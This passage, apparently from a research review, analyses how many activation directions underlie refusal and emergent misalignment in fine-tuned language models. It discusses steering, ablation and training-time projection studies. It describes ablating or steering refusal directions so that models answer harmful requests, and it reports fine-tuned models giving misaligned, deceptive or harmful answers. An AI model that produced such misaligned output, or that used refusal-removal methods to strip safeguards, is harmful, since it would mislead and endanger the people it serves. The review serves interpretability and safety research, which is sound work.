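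Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, made three refusal vectors for the same layer, one from a difference in means and two by training with different objectives. The vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the researchers identified which connections between the model's later components carry its effect. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, about a tenth of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect. The sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found for one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

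This is good evidence that the vectors' effects pass through the same connections. It is weaker evidence that the effects merge into one signal, because each connection carries a vector of thousands of numbers and could transmit two separate signals at once.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) used both adding and ablating to produce a single count. They define steering dimensionality as the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace that can reliably both induce and suppress a behavior, where adding more dimensions would help little. They compared subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For refusal of harmful requests, one dimension worked about as well as two, three or five.

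They also report that several distinct directions give comparable control. That claim is less certain because they extracted all the directions from the same set of activation differences. One method used the average difference and another used the first singular vector, and these are nearly the same direction when the average is large.

### Several inputs to one readout

A behavior can have both several independent directions and a single control if the directions are separate inputs to one readout. In the three-dimensional example, the behavior occurs when h·v exceeds 1, with v = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Suppose the behavior is refusal and each axis represents a different reason for it, with harm along e₁, a missing ability along e₂ and missing information along e₃. No layer computes one reason from another, so ablating one axis doesn't change the components along the other two.

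Refusal rates under steering can't distinguish the axes. Adding a·u to every activation raises h·v by the same amount, a(u·v), for every prompt. As a increases, prompts therefore cross the threshold in the same order for every u with positive u·v. All such vectors produce the same curve of refusal against over-refusal, though they need different values of a to reach the same point on it. Joad and colleagues found this trade-off.

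Ablation does distinguish the axes. The table gives h·v for three activations before and after ablation. The model refuses whenever h·v is above 1.

| Activation | No ablation | e₁ ablated | e₁ and e₂ ablated | v ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 3.46 | 2.31 | 1.15 | 0 |

Ablating e₁ stops refusal when two weak reasons barely add up to enough to trigger it. It has no effect when the only reason lies along e₂, and it doesn't stop refusal when all three reasons are strong. Ablating any one axis therefore works only in some cases, and ablating more of them helps, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for their independent directions. Their results are good evidence for several inputs, but they are also consistent with a single readout, as in this example, where the removal dimension is still one.

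Two other experiments fit this account. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes two refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT that are 75° apart, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself. Ablating either one mainly reduces refusals of its own kind of request. Joad and colleagues ablated their directions on a mixed set of requests. In Gemma, ablating a direction computed from a single category changed at most 14% of the refusals, while ablating one computed from all 11 categories changed 81%. Similarly, the average of the three axes in the example points along v.

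The numbers from Joad and colleagues call for some caution. They write that ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but their table shows that it changed only 2% of refusals in Gemma and 14% in Llama. These low figures are also hard to reconcile with the 2024 result, in which one safety direction was enough.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses a variance-based count instead, and puts the effective dimension of the activations that carry the refusal decision at 8 to 15. This is consistent with a single direction controlling refusal, since the effective dimension also counts variation that has no effect on the behavior.

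### Refusal on instruction

A single subspace may not control every refusal. Wang and colleagues also studied models that refuse harmless requests because the prompt tells them to refuse everything. The subspace for safety refusals had little effect on these refusals. Subspaces built specifically for them did no better, even with five dimensions. Ablating these subspaces didn't stop the refusals in Llama, and it made Qwen's answers less coherent.

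Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a much richer geometry, but the failure of one five-dimensional subspace doesn't show that the removal dimension is above five, since a better-chosen subspace might succeed. They built the subspace from activations at the last token of finished answers, which may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. They also ablated only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could write the same directions again.

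In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, some of the refusal signal is in the reasoning text. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this text partly counteracts steering unless the model regenerates it while steered. Ablating a direction only while such a model writes its final answer would not remove that part of the signal.

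## Removing misalignment directions while a fine-tuned model runs

Researchers have also tested ablation on models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned. In the best-known case, ablating one direction stopped almost all misaligned answers. Ablation worked less well in later tests on other models, and in one it more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

### How much one direction removes

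The best-known case is in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues. According to Nadaf's detailed review, they took a difference-in-means direction from layer 24 of a model organism and ablated it at every layer, which cut the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating it at layer 24 alone cut the share to 4%. Ablating the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in model organisms trained on other data and with other setups.

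Two studies from 2026 had weaker results. Nadaf ablated a persona subspace of up to four dimensions per layer at three of a model's 48 layers. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, then ablated that model's own misalignment direction. They used 800 answers per condition.

| Study | Ablation | Misaligned answers, before → after |
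|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | One direction, every layer | 17% → 0.25% |
| Soligo and colleagues | One direction, layer 24 only | 17% → 4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | One direction, every layer | 21.4% → 3.1% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | One direction, most effective band of layers | 21.4% → 9.8% |
| Nadaf | Up to four directions per layer, three layers | 27.9% → 17.7% |

In both 2026 studies, ablating random directions made almost no difference (28.2% for Nadaf and about 22% for Drake and Eberstadt), so the drops aren't a general effect of editing activations. But the drop to 3.1% overstates the improvement, because Drake and Eberstadt count misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones. An edit that garbles the output therefore lowers the rate by itself. Ablating at every layer reduced coherence, but ablating in the narrower band did not.

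Nadaf suggests that the effect may be weak because misalignment has other routes to the output, or because ablating at generation time is a weaker operation than the one Nadaf used during training. The choice of subspace may also matter, since Nadaf extracted it from the model before any fine-tuning. Ablating up to four dimensions at three layers had less effect here than ablating one dimension at every layer had for Soligo and colleagues, so the number of ablated dimensions is hard to interpret without knowing the layers and the extraction method.

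Directions that strongly induce misalignment may do little to reduce it when subtracted. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes subtracting single sparse-autoencoder features in models misaligned by medical, legal and security data. One feature in Gemma 2 lowered the misalignment rate to nearly 1% in all three domains when subtracted, but the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reduce it across domains. Researchers therefore still need an ablation test to learn whether removing a vector reduces misalignment, even if they know the vector induces it.

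### Where misalignment is written and where it is read

Soligo and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning writes the misalignment direction into the residual stream directly. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. A rank-one adapter adds

b(a·x)

to the output of a weight matrix with input x, where a and b are learned vectors. Whatever the input, the adapter writes only along b. The cosine between b and the misalignment direction v was 0.04. Removing v from the adapter's update, rather than from the residual stream, lowered misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%.

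The cosine between v and b is 0.04, so v accounts for only 0.16% of the squared length of b, and removing it leaves b almost unchanged. But ablating v from the residual stream stops nearly all the misalignment. Most of the signal along v must therefore come from later layers that respond to b. For example, if the adapter adds 10 units along b and the next layer adds half as much along v, the component along v is 0.4 from the adapter plus 5 from the next layer. Removing v from the adapter leaves about 5 units, while ablating v everywhere leaves none.

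Under this interpretation, fine-tuning writes along b, and the layers that produce the answer read along v. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, but they don't count as two misalignment dimensions because they are successive steps in one process. They would fail the test of representational independence from the refusal experiments, since removing b also removes most of v. Nadaf notes that their cosine of 0.04 is about 2.9 standard deviations above the value expected for random directions, and that by layer 40 the corresponding differences in activations have a cosine of 0.42.

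Nadaf found a similar gap between weights and activations in three model organisms. The persona subspace held only 0.3% of their total weight change, and subtracting that part did not selectively reduce misalignment. This is weaker evidence than the adapter result, because Nadaf compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of having the edited models write their own.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* traces the misalignment direction at layer 23 to attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. For each of three model organisms built from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the study identified the five heads that contribute most to this direction, then replaced their outputs with the corresponding outputs from the original model while the organism generated text.

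| Training data | Misaligned answers, before → after | Heads' share of the shift toward the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% → 22.9% | 22% |
| Financial | 50.7% → 12.5% | 48% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% → 11.1% | 52% |

Each share in the last column is the average shift that the five heads cause when transplanted into the original model, divided by the average full shift from the original model to the organism. Both averages are from the paper. Other components must write the rest of the shift. Misalignment fell least in the medical organism, where the heads contribute the smallest share. That fits the idea that these heads work by writing the direction, though three organisms and nine test prompts are too few to establish it.

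### Why one successful ablation does not make misalignment one-dimensional

Soligo and colleagues warned that the success of a single direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions. Their result shows that the removal dimension of one model organism is 1, if a residual rate of 0.25% counts as removal. It doesn't show how many directions contribute to v, or how many others affect what kind of misaligned answer the model gives.

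The alignment threshold of 30 can also hide directions that remain active after ablation. Suppose four orthogonal directions each contribute 0.3 to a total, and answers fall below the threshold when the total exceeds 1. Ablating any one direction lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.9, so the misaligned answers stop even though the other three directions are still active. A prompt that raises each remaining contribution to 0.4 would bring the total back to 1.2, and misalignment would return.

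Researchers could detect this with little effort by testing the ablated model on prompts that elicit more misalignment than the standard set, and by comparing its average alignment scores with those of the original model.

### A direction that raised misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. They extracted a misalignment direction from each model and ablated each direction from the medical model.

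| Direction ablated from the medical model | Misaligned and coherent answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own (layer 32) | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's (layer 32) | 15.28% |

Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar test in Qwen, where ablating a direction derived from insecure code also failed to remove the misalignment caused by medical advice.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the format of the training data. The medical, financial and sports datasets from earlier research contain advice to users, while the insecure-code dataset contains programs for the model to complete. To separate format from content, they rewrote some of the data, for example turning a question about donating blood after starting an exercise routine into a programming task with the same facts as data fields. Misalignment was lower in code format for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on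 average.

The format of the training data also changed the directions. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the direction from medical advice had an average cosine of 0.46 with the direction from the same advice rewritten as code. It had a cosine of 0.80 with a direction from training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which have little to do with medicine but were in chat format. Earlier successes in transferring a direction between organisms may therefore be due in large part to the shared advice format.

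In Olmo, the medical and insecure-code directions had an average cosine of −0.04. This explains why ablating the insecure-code direction didn't help, but not why it more than tripled the rate. The increase may have happened because zero isn't a neutral value for this component. Suppose that, along the insecure-code direction, the medical model's aligned answers average −5 and its misaligned ones −3. Ablation would move both to 0, past the misaligned average, and so act like steering toward misalignment. Setting the component to its average on aligned answers, instead of zero, would test this explanation.

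General damage to the model is another possible explanation, since Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a random direction. Removing random directions had almost no effect in the Qwen experiments, but this usually removes much less of the activation than removing a direction extracted from a model's answers. Neither explanation requires the medical model to have a second misalignment dimension, so the Olmo result is better evidence against a universal direction than for a particular number of directions within one model.

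### Whether later layers can restore the signal

Soligo and colleagues got 4% from ablating at layer 24 and 0.25% from ablating at every layer. Much of the difference is probably because later layers write the direction back in, but some may be because ablating at every layer also changes what the layers before layer 24 compute.

An ablation also has to be applied within each layer to completely prevent components from writing the direction back into the residual stream. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes projecting a direction out of the residual stream at each layer's input, between attention and the MLP, and at the layer's output. Later components then can't read anything that earlier ones wrote along that direction.

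Later layers could still compensate along other directions even if v is ablated everywhere. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such compensation in experiments on factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it redundancy.

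*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of self-repair to layer normalization. Ablating an attention head can shorten the residual stream vector, and normalization then scales up what remains. This made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the figure is only a rough indication.

For a single direction, rescaling should usually matter much less. If an activation has cosine c with v, ablating v strengthens the remaining components by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²) after normalization, which is a 0.5% increase when c is 0.1 and 15% when c is 0.5. Active compensation by later layers could be larger, but none of these ablation studies measured it in a misaligned model.

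### Repeating the ablation

The obvious next experiment is to ablate a misalignment direction, extract a second one from the misalignment that remains, ablate both, and continue. No published study appears to have done this or measured how misalignment changes as more directions are ablated. Wollschläger and colleagues ran the closest equivalent on refusal. They ablated growing sets of independent directions, and the effect leveled off after about four.

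Nadaf extracted a subspace a second time, but from the original model rather than a misaligned one, and after editing weights rather than activations. The edit kept six weight matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 from writing to the persona subspace. About 97% of the new subspace lay inside the targeted one, because other layers could still write to it. Repeated searches after such an incomplete edit would keep finding the same directions.

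A proper search could run as follows:

1. Sample answers from the misaligned model and have a judge score them. Compute the difference-in-means direction v₁ between misaligned and aligned answers, using the same mix of prompts for both so that v₁ doesn't encode their topics.
2. Ablate v₁ at every layer and token position, including the points within each layer.
3. Measure misalignment and coherence on a separate set of prompts.
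4. With the ablation still in place, sample new answers and extract v₂ from their activations in the same way.
5. Ablate v₁ and v₂ together, and repeat steps 3 to 5 with each new direction.

Each new direction is automatically orthogonal to the earlier ones, as in INLP. If rounding or a different extraction method makes the directions non-orthogonal, the general projection formula that Wang and colleagues use for refusal still removes their whole span.

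Step 4 needs new answers because projecting v₁ out of the activations it came from is mean projection, which leaves no second difference in means. The search would end after one round, however the model behaves. Running the old answers through the ablated model would avoid this, since ablation in the early layers also changes later activations in other ways. But the search would then find what distinguishes misaligned text from aligned text, and a model may represent that difference without ever producing misaligned text itself.

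Each round also needs a control that replaces the newest direction with a random one, preferably repeated with several random directions. Nadaf notes that a random subspace carries a far smaller share of the activations than one the model uses, so a fairer control would match this share. Researchers should also check coherence separately and report the misalignment rate both for all answers and for coherent answers only.

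Another check is to fit the new direction, v₂, separately to each half of the data. If the two results are very different, v₂ could be mostly noise, and we learn little from ablating it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted directions this way for a different behavior, in which a model's answers derail, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Ablating them at every layer cut derailed answers from 21 of 50 to 9 in one test and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other.

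The search should stop when the misalignment rate is no higher than before fine-tuning and the model is still coherent. The number of directions ablated is then an upper bound on the removal dimension. The search should also stop if ablating a new direction works no better than ablating random ones, if the two halves give different results, or if the model becomes incoherent. In those cases the search has failed, and more directions may remain.

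If the search finds v₂, researchers could test whether the model was already using it by comparing the component along v₂ in the intact model's misaligned answers with the component after v₁ is removed. A large increase would suggest that later layers were compensating, and that the intact model depends on v₂ less than the search implies.

### The cost of further rounds

Each successful round makes misaligned answers rarer, so finding the next direction requires sampling more answers. At a misalignment rate p, collecting 50 misaligned answers requires sampling 50/p answers on average. The last column below gives the number of answers needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that another ablation halves the rate, at the 5% significance level.

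| Ablation already in place | Rate left | Samples for 50 misaligned answers | Answers per condition to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, three layers | 17.7% | 280 | 230 |
| Drake and Eberstadt, band of layers | 9.8% | 510 | 440 |
| Drake and Eberstadt, every layer | 3.1% | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Li and colleagues, own direction | 1.30% | 3,850 | 3,600 |
| Soligo and colleagues, every layer | 0.25% | 20,000 | 19,000 |

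If 0.25% of answers were misaligned, 20,000 samples would yield 50 misaligned answers on average, but a 95% chance of getting at least 50 would require about 25,000 samples. Each random control would add another 19,000 answers for a judge to score.

Fifty answers may be enough for a strong direction. Drake and Eberstadt extracted directions from 38 to 177 misaligned answers each and estimated a split-half reliability of about 0.98. (One of their fine-tuning runs produced too few misaligned answers to extract a direction at all.) A second direction is likely to be weaker. If the true averages are a distance δ apart, and individual activations typically lie a distance S from their average, a direction from n independent misaligned answers has a cosine with the true one of roughly

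1/√(1 + S²/(nδ²))

when there are many more aligned answers. With δ = 0.2S, 50 answers give a cosine of about 0.82. If the difference is half as large, 50 answers give only 0.58, and reaching 0.82 takes 200. At a rate of 0.25%, that means 80,000 samples.

At such low rates, many of the answers marked as misaligned may be judging errors. The judge in Drake and Eberstadt's study disagreed with GPT-4o about misalignment in 2.2% of 678 answers, and their models trained on good medical advice still scored around 1%. Soligo and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, but a rate of 0.25% could easily be no higher than the rate in a model that was never misaligned. If so, the search in that model organism should stop after one direction.

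Drake and Eberstadt's medical model looks like a better candidate. With its direction ablated at every layer, 3.1% of answers were still misaligned, so extracting a second direction would take about 1,600 samples, though the loss of coherence would need to be addressed first. Sampling only the prompts that elicit the most misalignment would reduce that number further. In Nadaf's fine-tuned models, misalignment rates ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. But a direction extracted from a few questions may encode their subject matter instead of misalignment, so the test prompts in step 3 would have to cover other topics.

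## Comparing directions and behaviors across misaligned models

No published study seems to have applied repeated ablation to a misaligned model, so most claims about how many dimensions misalignment has come from studies that compare models instead. Researchers collect activations, weight changes or behavior scores, then calculate how many components account for most of the variation, or how closely the components from one model or topic match those from another.

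### Spectra and overlaps

Suppose a researcher runs four prompts through a fine-tuned model and through the original, and subtracts the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's. With three coordinates, the differences might be

(4, 3, 0), (4, −3, 0), (4, 0, 1), (4, 0, −1)

Principal component analysis subtracts the average, here (4, 0, 0), before finding the directions of greatest variance. The remainders vary only along the second and third coordinates, with variances of 4.5 and 0.5. The largest component holds 90% of the variance, and the participation ratio is

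(4.5 + 0.5)² / (4.5² + 0.5²) = 25/20.5 ≈ 1.22

Fine-tuning moved every activation by 4 along the first coordinate, and subtracting the average removed that shift. The remaining changes look almost one-dimensional. If the common shift causes the misalignment, ablating both principal components leaves the misalignment intact. Without subtracting the average, the mean squares are 16, 4.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.59, and the common shift is the largest component.

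The share held by the top few components is even less informative. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, the top ten hold 60–70%. If they hold 65%, the participation ratio could be as low as 2.4, if one component holds nearly all of that share, or as high as 24, if the ten hold equal shares. The 60–70% figure also comes from activations on misaligned answers, and activations on aligned answers to the same prompts might have a similar spectrum.

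To compare two k-dimensional subspaces, put an orthonormal basis for each into the columns of matrices A and B. Their overlap is

‖AᵀB‖² / k

which means squaring all the dot products between columns of A and columns of B, adding them up and dividing by k. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/d. For example, the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂ and the plane spanned by e₁ and (e₂ + e₃)/√2 have dot products of 1, 0, 0 and 0.71, so their overlap is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. In three dimensions this is unremarkable, because chance is 0.67. In 5,120 dimensions chance would be 0.0004.

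Because overlap is an average, an overlap of 0.5 between two four-dimensional subspaces could mean that they share two directions and are orthogonal in the other two, or that every direction in one is at 45° to the other.

Even repeats of the same experiment can have an overlap well below 1. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the 16 leading directions of the weight changes from fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. The overlaps were 0.26 to 0.32 in one small model and 0.34 to 0.51 in another, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for random subspaces. In the second model, runs on different data overlapped by 0.12 to 0.13, which is far above chance but only about a quarter to a third of the overlap between repeat runs.

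### A persona subspace in the original model

Nadaf looked for a structure behind emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data. The method gives the model the same text with two different descriptions of its writer:

1. Generate an answer to a question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).
2. Run the model on this answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once after one describing a carefully cautious writer.
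3. Average the residual stream over the answer's tokens in each run, and subtract the cautious average from the reckless one.

Nadaf verified that the answer's tokens were identical in both runs, so the difference can't come from the answer's text. It can still come from the wording of the system prompts, since attention carries information from the prompts into the answer's tokens. The procedure also doesn't show that the model would act on either description.

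Twelve questions per domain and 24 middle layers gave 288 differences for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). For each domain, Nadaf kept the four leading singular vectors, which are like principal components calculated without subtracting the average. The six pairs of domains had a mean overlap of 0.513, ranging from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports. The mean is 657 times the overlap expected by chance, which is 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

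The four domains clearly have something in common, but that does not show that misalignment has four dimensions. Nadaf fixed the rank at four before the extraction, so every domain would have had a four-dimensional subspace whatever the data. The stable rank, which is the total variation divided by the variation along the leading direction, is a better guide. It was between 2.01 and 2.33, so the leading direction held 43% to 50% of the total. Even that may overstate the number of dimensions at any one layer, because Nadaf pooled the differences from 24 layers, and a single direction that rotates gradually from layer to layer would spread over several dimensions.

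Nadaf then combined the sixteen directions from the four domains into an eight-dimensional shared core, which captured between 89% (code) and 94% (sports) of each domain's subspace. The right baseline for this figure is at least 50%, because the eight directions that best fit a set of sixteen capture at least half of it on average, even if the domains have nothing in common. The paper again lists a chance level of 0.00078, which is too low here.

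The study is a single-author preprint, and all its measurements come from this one model.

### Controls for style and topic

To test whether the shared structure was specific to recklessness, Nadaf repeated the extraction with system prompts that differed in topic or in writing style, such as formal versus casual.

| Contrast between system prompts | Mean overlap across domains | Overlap of its core with the persona core |
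|---|---|---|
| Persona (reckless or cautious) | 0.513 | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |

The topic subspaces overlap at more than 580 times the chance level, so the ratio of 657 for persona is much less impressive than it sounds. Subspaces extracted from the same model in the same way evidently tend to overlap, so random subspaces are too weak a baseline.

Style overlaps across domains more than persona does. Nadaf argues that this comparison is unfair, because formal writing looks much the same in medicine as in code, and that it is more useful to ask whether the persona core lies inside the style core. The overlap between the two cores is 0.182, which is below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf set in advance but well above the chance level of 0.0016. Nadaf concludes that about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core.

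This percentage is an average over eight directions. The eight squared cosines between the two cores add up to 8 × 0.182 ≈ 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only the largest one or two are appreciable, so at least one direction in the persona core must lie mostly inside the style core. If that direction is the one that changes the model's behavior, much of the change could be in tone, even though most of the persona core has little to do with style.

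The subspace also overlaps with a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character (mean cosine 0.565). Only interventions can show which part matters. Nadaf ran several, including some during fine-tuning, but on a separate version of the subspace, extracted at three individual layers.

### What three fine-tuned models have in common

Nadaf also measured how fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted the activations of three published model organisms. An index of how closely the three shifts agree averaged 0.90 across 24 layers, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size.

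Random adapters are a weak control here because they are untrained. The three organisms all learned to give advice in a chat, which could shift their activations similarly even if the advice were good. Organisms trained on good advice in the same format would be a better baseline. Format probably also helps explain why Li and colleagues' insecure-code direction failed to transfer to the medical model in Olmo.

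Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the activation shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes on training prompts with those on evaluation prompts and found moderate to high overlap. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more similar when the activations on the two sets of prompts were more similar. This is another reason to suspect that a shared shift partly reflects how similarly the model represents the prompts.

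Two other studies compare parts of the model instead of directions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) prunes weights associated with each of the same three kinds of bad advice. In all three models tested, the pruned sets overlapped more with each other than with a set based on TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions. But TriviaQA differs from the advice datasets in both format and harmfulness, so either difference could explain the greater overlap.

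The other is *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, the study in which replacing five attention heads reduced misalignment in each of three organisms. To choose the heads, Haseeb and Tahir ranked all 368 heads before layer 23 for each organism, by how far each head moved the original model's activations toward that organism's misalignment direction. Three heads, two at layer 21 and one at layer 18, were in the top five for all three organisms. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads in all three would be 5³/368², or about 0.001.

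Haseeb and Tahir then transplanted the outputs of these three heads from one organism into another. They measured how much this restored the second organism's preference for fixed misaligned answers, relative to using the original model's outputs. On average, the transplants restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the organism's own heads. The heads therefore seem to have similar effects in each organism, at least on this measure, which doesn't involve generating answers.

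The shared ranking is weaker evidence of a shared misalignment direction. Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical organism wrote. Any difference in tone or subject within these pairs is therefore part of all three directions, and the heads that write it could rank highly in every organism. Using the same pairs to rank the heads of an organism trained on good medical advice would help test this.

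Several heads can write along one direction, and a single head can write along many, so counting the shared heads doesn't give the number of dimensions either.

### Curvature in the weights

Nadaf built an eight-dimensional subspace, called the write core, from the weight changes in the three organisms and measured how sharply a loss rises as the weights move along each of its directions. The resulting participation ratio of 3.55 describes curvature in the space of the model's weights, not the number of misalignment dimensions. A random eight-dimensional subspace had a ratio of 7.12, close to the maximum of 8.

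The write core has a lower ratio because a few of its directions have very high curvature, not because fewer directions matter. When Nadaf sorted both sets of directions by curvature, each one in the write core had more curvature than its random counterpart, and the total was 6.92 times as high. For example, curvatures of 8, 2 and 2 have a participation ratio of 2, while curvatures of 1, 1 and 1 have a ratio of 3, even though every number in the first set is larger.

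Nadaf made this measurement to test whether misalignment lies along a flat direction, where the model could drift without increasing the loss. The loss rose with the square of the distance in every direction tested, so there was no sign of a flat one. Nadaf did not build a write core from harmless fine-tuning, which might have the same high curvature, so the result does not show that high curvature is specific to misalignment. Nadaf also did not measure how the write core relates to the persona subspace in the activations, and acknowledges that treating them as one structure is an interpretation.

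### Steering with principal components

Varying the number of components in an intervention should provide more evidence about dimension than a spectrum does. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and recorded how this changed its activations on 6,000 coding requests. They used the average change at each layer as a steering vector for the original model, and also built steering vectors from the top k principal components of the changes.

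They tested each vector at layers 22 to 25 on 313 requests that a model should refuse, taken from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and counted the answers that were both harmful and coherent.

| Steering vector | Harmful, coherent answers |
|---|---|
| Top component | 0% |
| Top 2 | 3.8% |
| Top 3 | 7.0% |
| Top 5 | 8.6% |
| Top 7 | 9.9% |
| Top 10 | 13.4% |
| Top 15 | 13.1% |
| Average change | 33.6% |

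Cao and colleagues conclude that the steering vectors have an approximately low-rank structure, with the main harmful direction concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace. The average change is a single direction at each layer, yet it produced more than twice as many harmful answers as any combination of components, so the table doesn't show that misalignment needs about ten dimensions. The components come from data with the average subtracted, so they describe how the change differs between coding requests and, as in the four-prompt example, can miss much of what all the changes have in common.

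The vectors built from several components are also single directions. Cao and colleagues added the top k components into one vector, weighting each by its share of the variance, and scaled the result to the length of the average change. They also flipped any component that pointed against the average change, and adding more components may have helped mainly by bringing the vector closer to that change. The results may level off after ten components because later ones have small weights and hardly alter the sum.

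Even the shape of the curve is uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, steering with the average change at the same layers and strength produced 23.3% harmful answers instead of 33.6%. The two settings are nominally identical, yet the gap between them is about as large as the rise from two components to ten.

The unsteered model refused all 313 requests in the benchmark, so a vector could score highly just by weakening refusal. Testing the vectors on harmless open-ended questions, as most research on emergent misalignment does, would show whether they also cause broader misalignment.

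### Behaviors across models and datasets

Domingues and colleagues calculated an effective dimension of 1.63, the lowest in this literature, for eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They used behavior scores rather than activations. The eight behaviors were abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each score is the increase in a behavior as a fraction of the largest possible increase. With eight scores, the effective dimension could not have exceeded eight.

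The first component explains 77.5% of the variance and raises all eight scores together. The second explains 9.8% and is mostly deception, and the third explains 4.1% and is mostly CBRN. Deception and CBRN also had the weakest correlations with the average of all eight scores, at 0.65 and 0.59, compared with 0.74 to 0.92 for the other behaviors. In Gemma-4-31B, for example, deception rose by 0.425 on average, while no other score rose by more than 0.066.

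Some of this independence may come from the scoring. The two judge models' scores matched human labels least well on deception and CBRN, although each comparison used only about 22 answers.

The strong first component could also reflect differences between models rather than a single underlying kind of misalignment. Before calculating it, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average scores, which removed the average differences between datasets such as medical advice and insecure code. Much of the remaining variation is between models. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, the scores rose by 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and by 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The result is therefore better evidence of how susceptible each model is than of whether different training data cause the same kind of misbehavior.

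Other results from the benchmark suggest that the kinds do differ. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions that most studies use. In the median pair, the models differed by 0.28 on at least one behavior, four times the difference expected from the choice of test items. In 63% of the pairs with a difference above 0.20, the largest difference was in deception.

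The usual questions can also fail to detect a change. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Fine-tuning on incorrect mathematics also gave a rate of 0.00 but raised the deception score by 0.31. An ablation that reduces the misalignment rate on the usual questions to zero could therefore leave deception or discrimination unchanged, and the removal dimension measured with those questions would be too low.

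## Blocking directions during fine-tuning

Ablating directions in a finished model shows which ones its behavior depends on. Blocking them during fine-tuning is a harder test, because gradient descent can fit the bad data in another way. Researchers have tried this with projections, penalties and steering, and the results range from no misalignment to about twice the usual amount.

### Projecting out the persona subspace

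Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting the persona subspace out of the residual stream. The projection removed up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, at every token position and on every forward pass. It also removed these directions from the gradients, so earlier layers got no training signal to write along them. Nadaf turned the projection off before generating the test answers, so the answers reflect what the weights had learned.

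A second set of runs applied the projection to the weight gradient instead. These runs trained only the two kinds of matrices that write to the residual stream, so they have their own baseline. The last column shows how often the model gave bad advice within the training domain.

| What training blocked | Misaligned answers | Bad advice in the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
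| Persona subspace, in the activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of equal rank, in the activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Nothing (two kinds of matrix trained) | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona subspace, in the weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Everything except the persona subspace, in the weight gradient | 11.5% | 50.7% |

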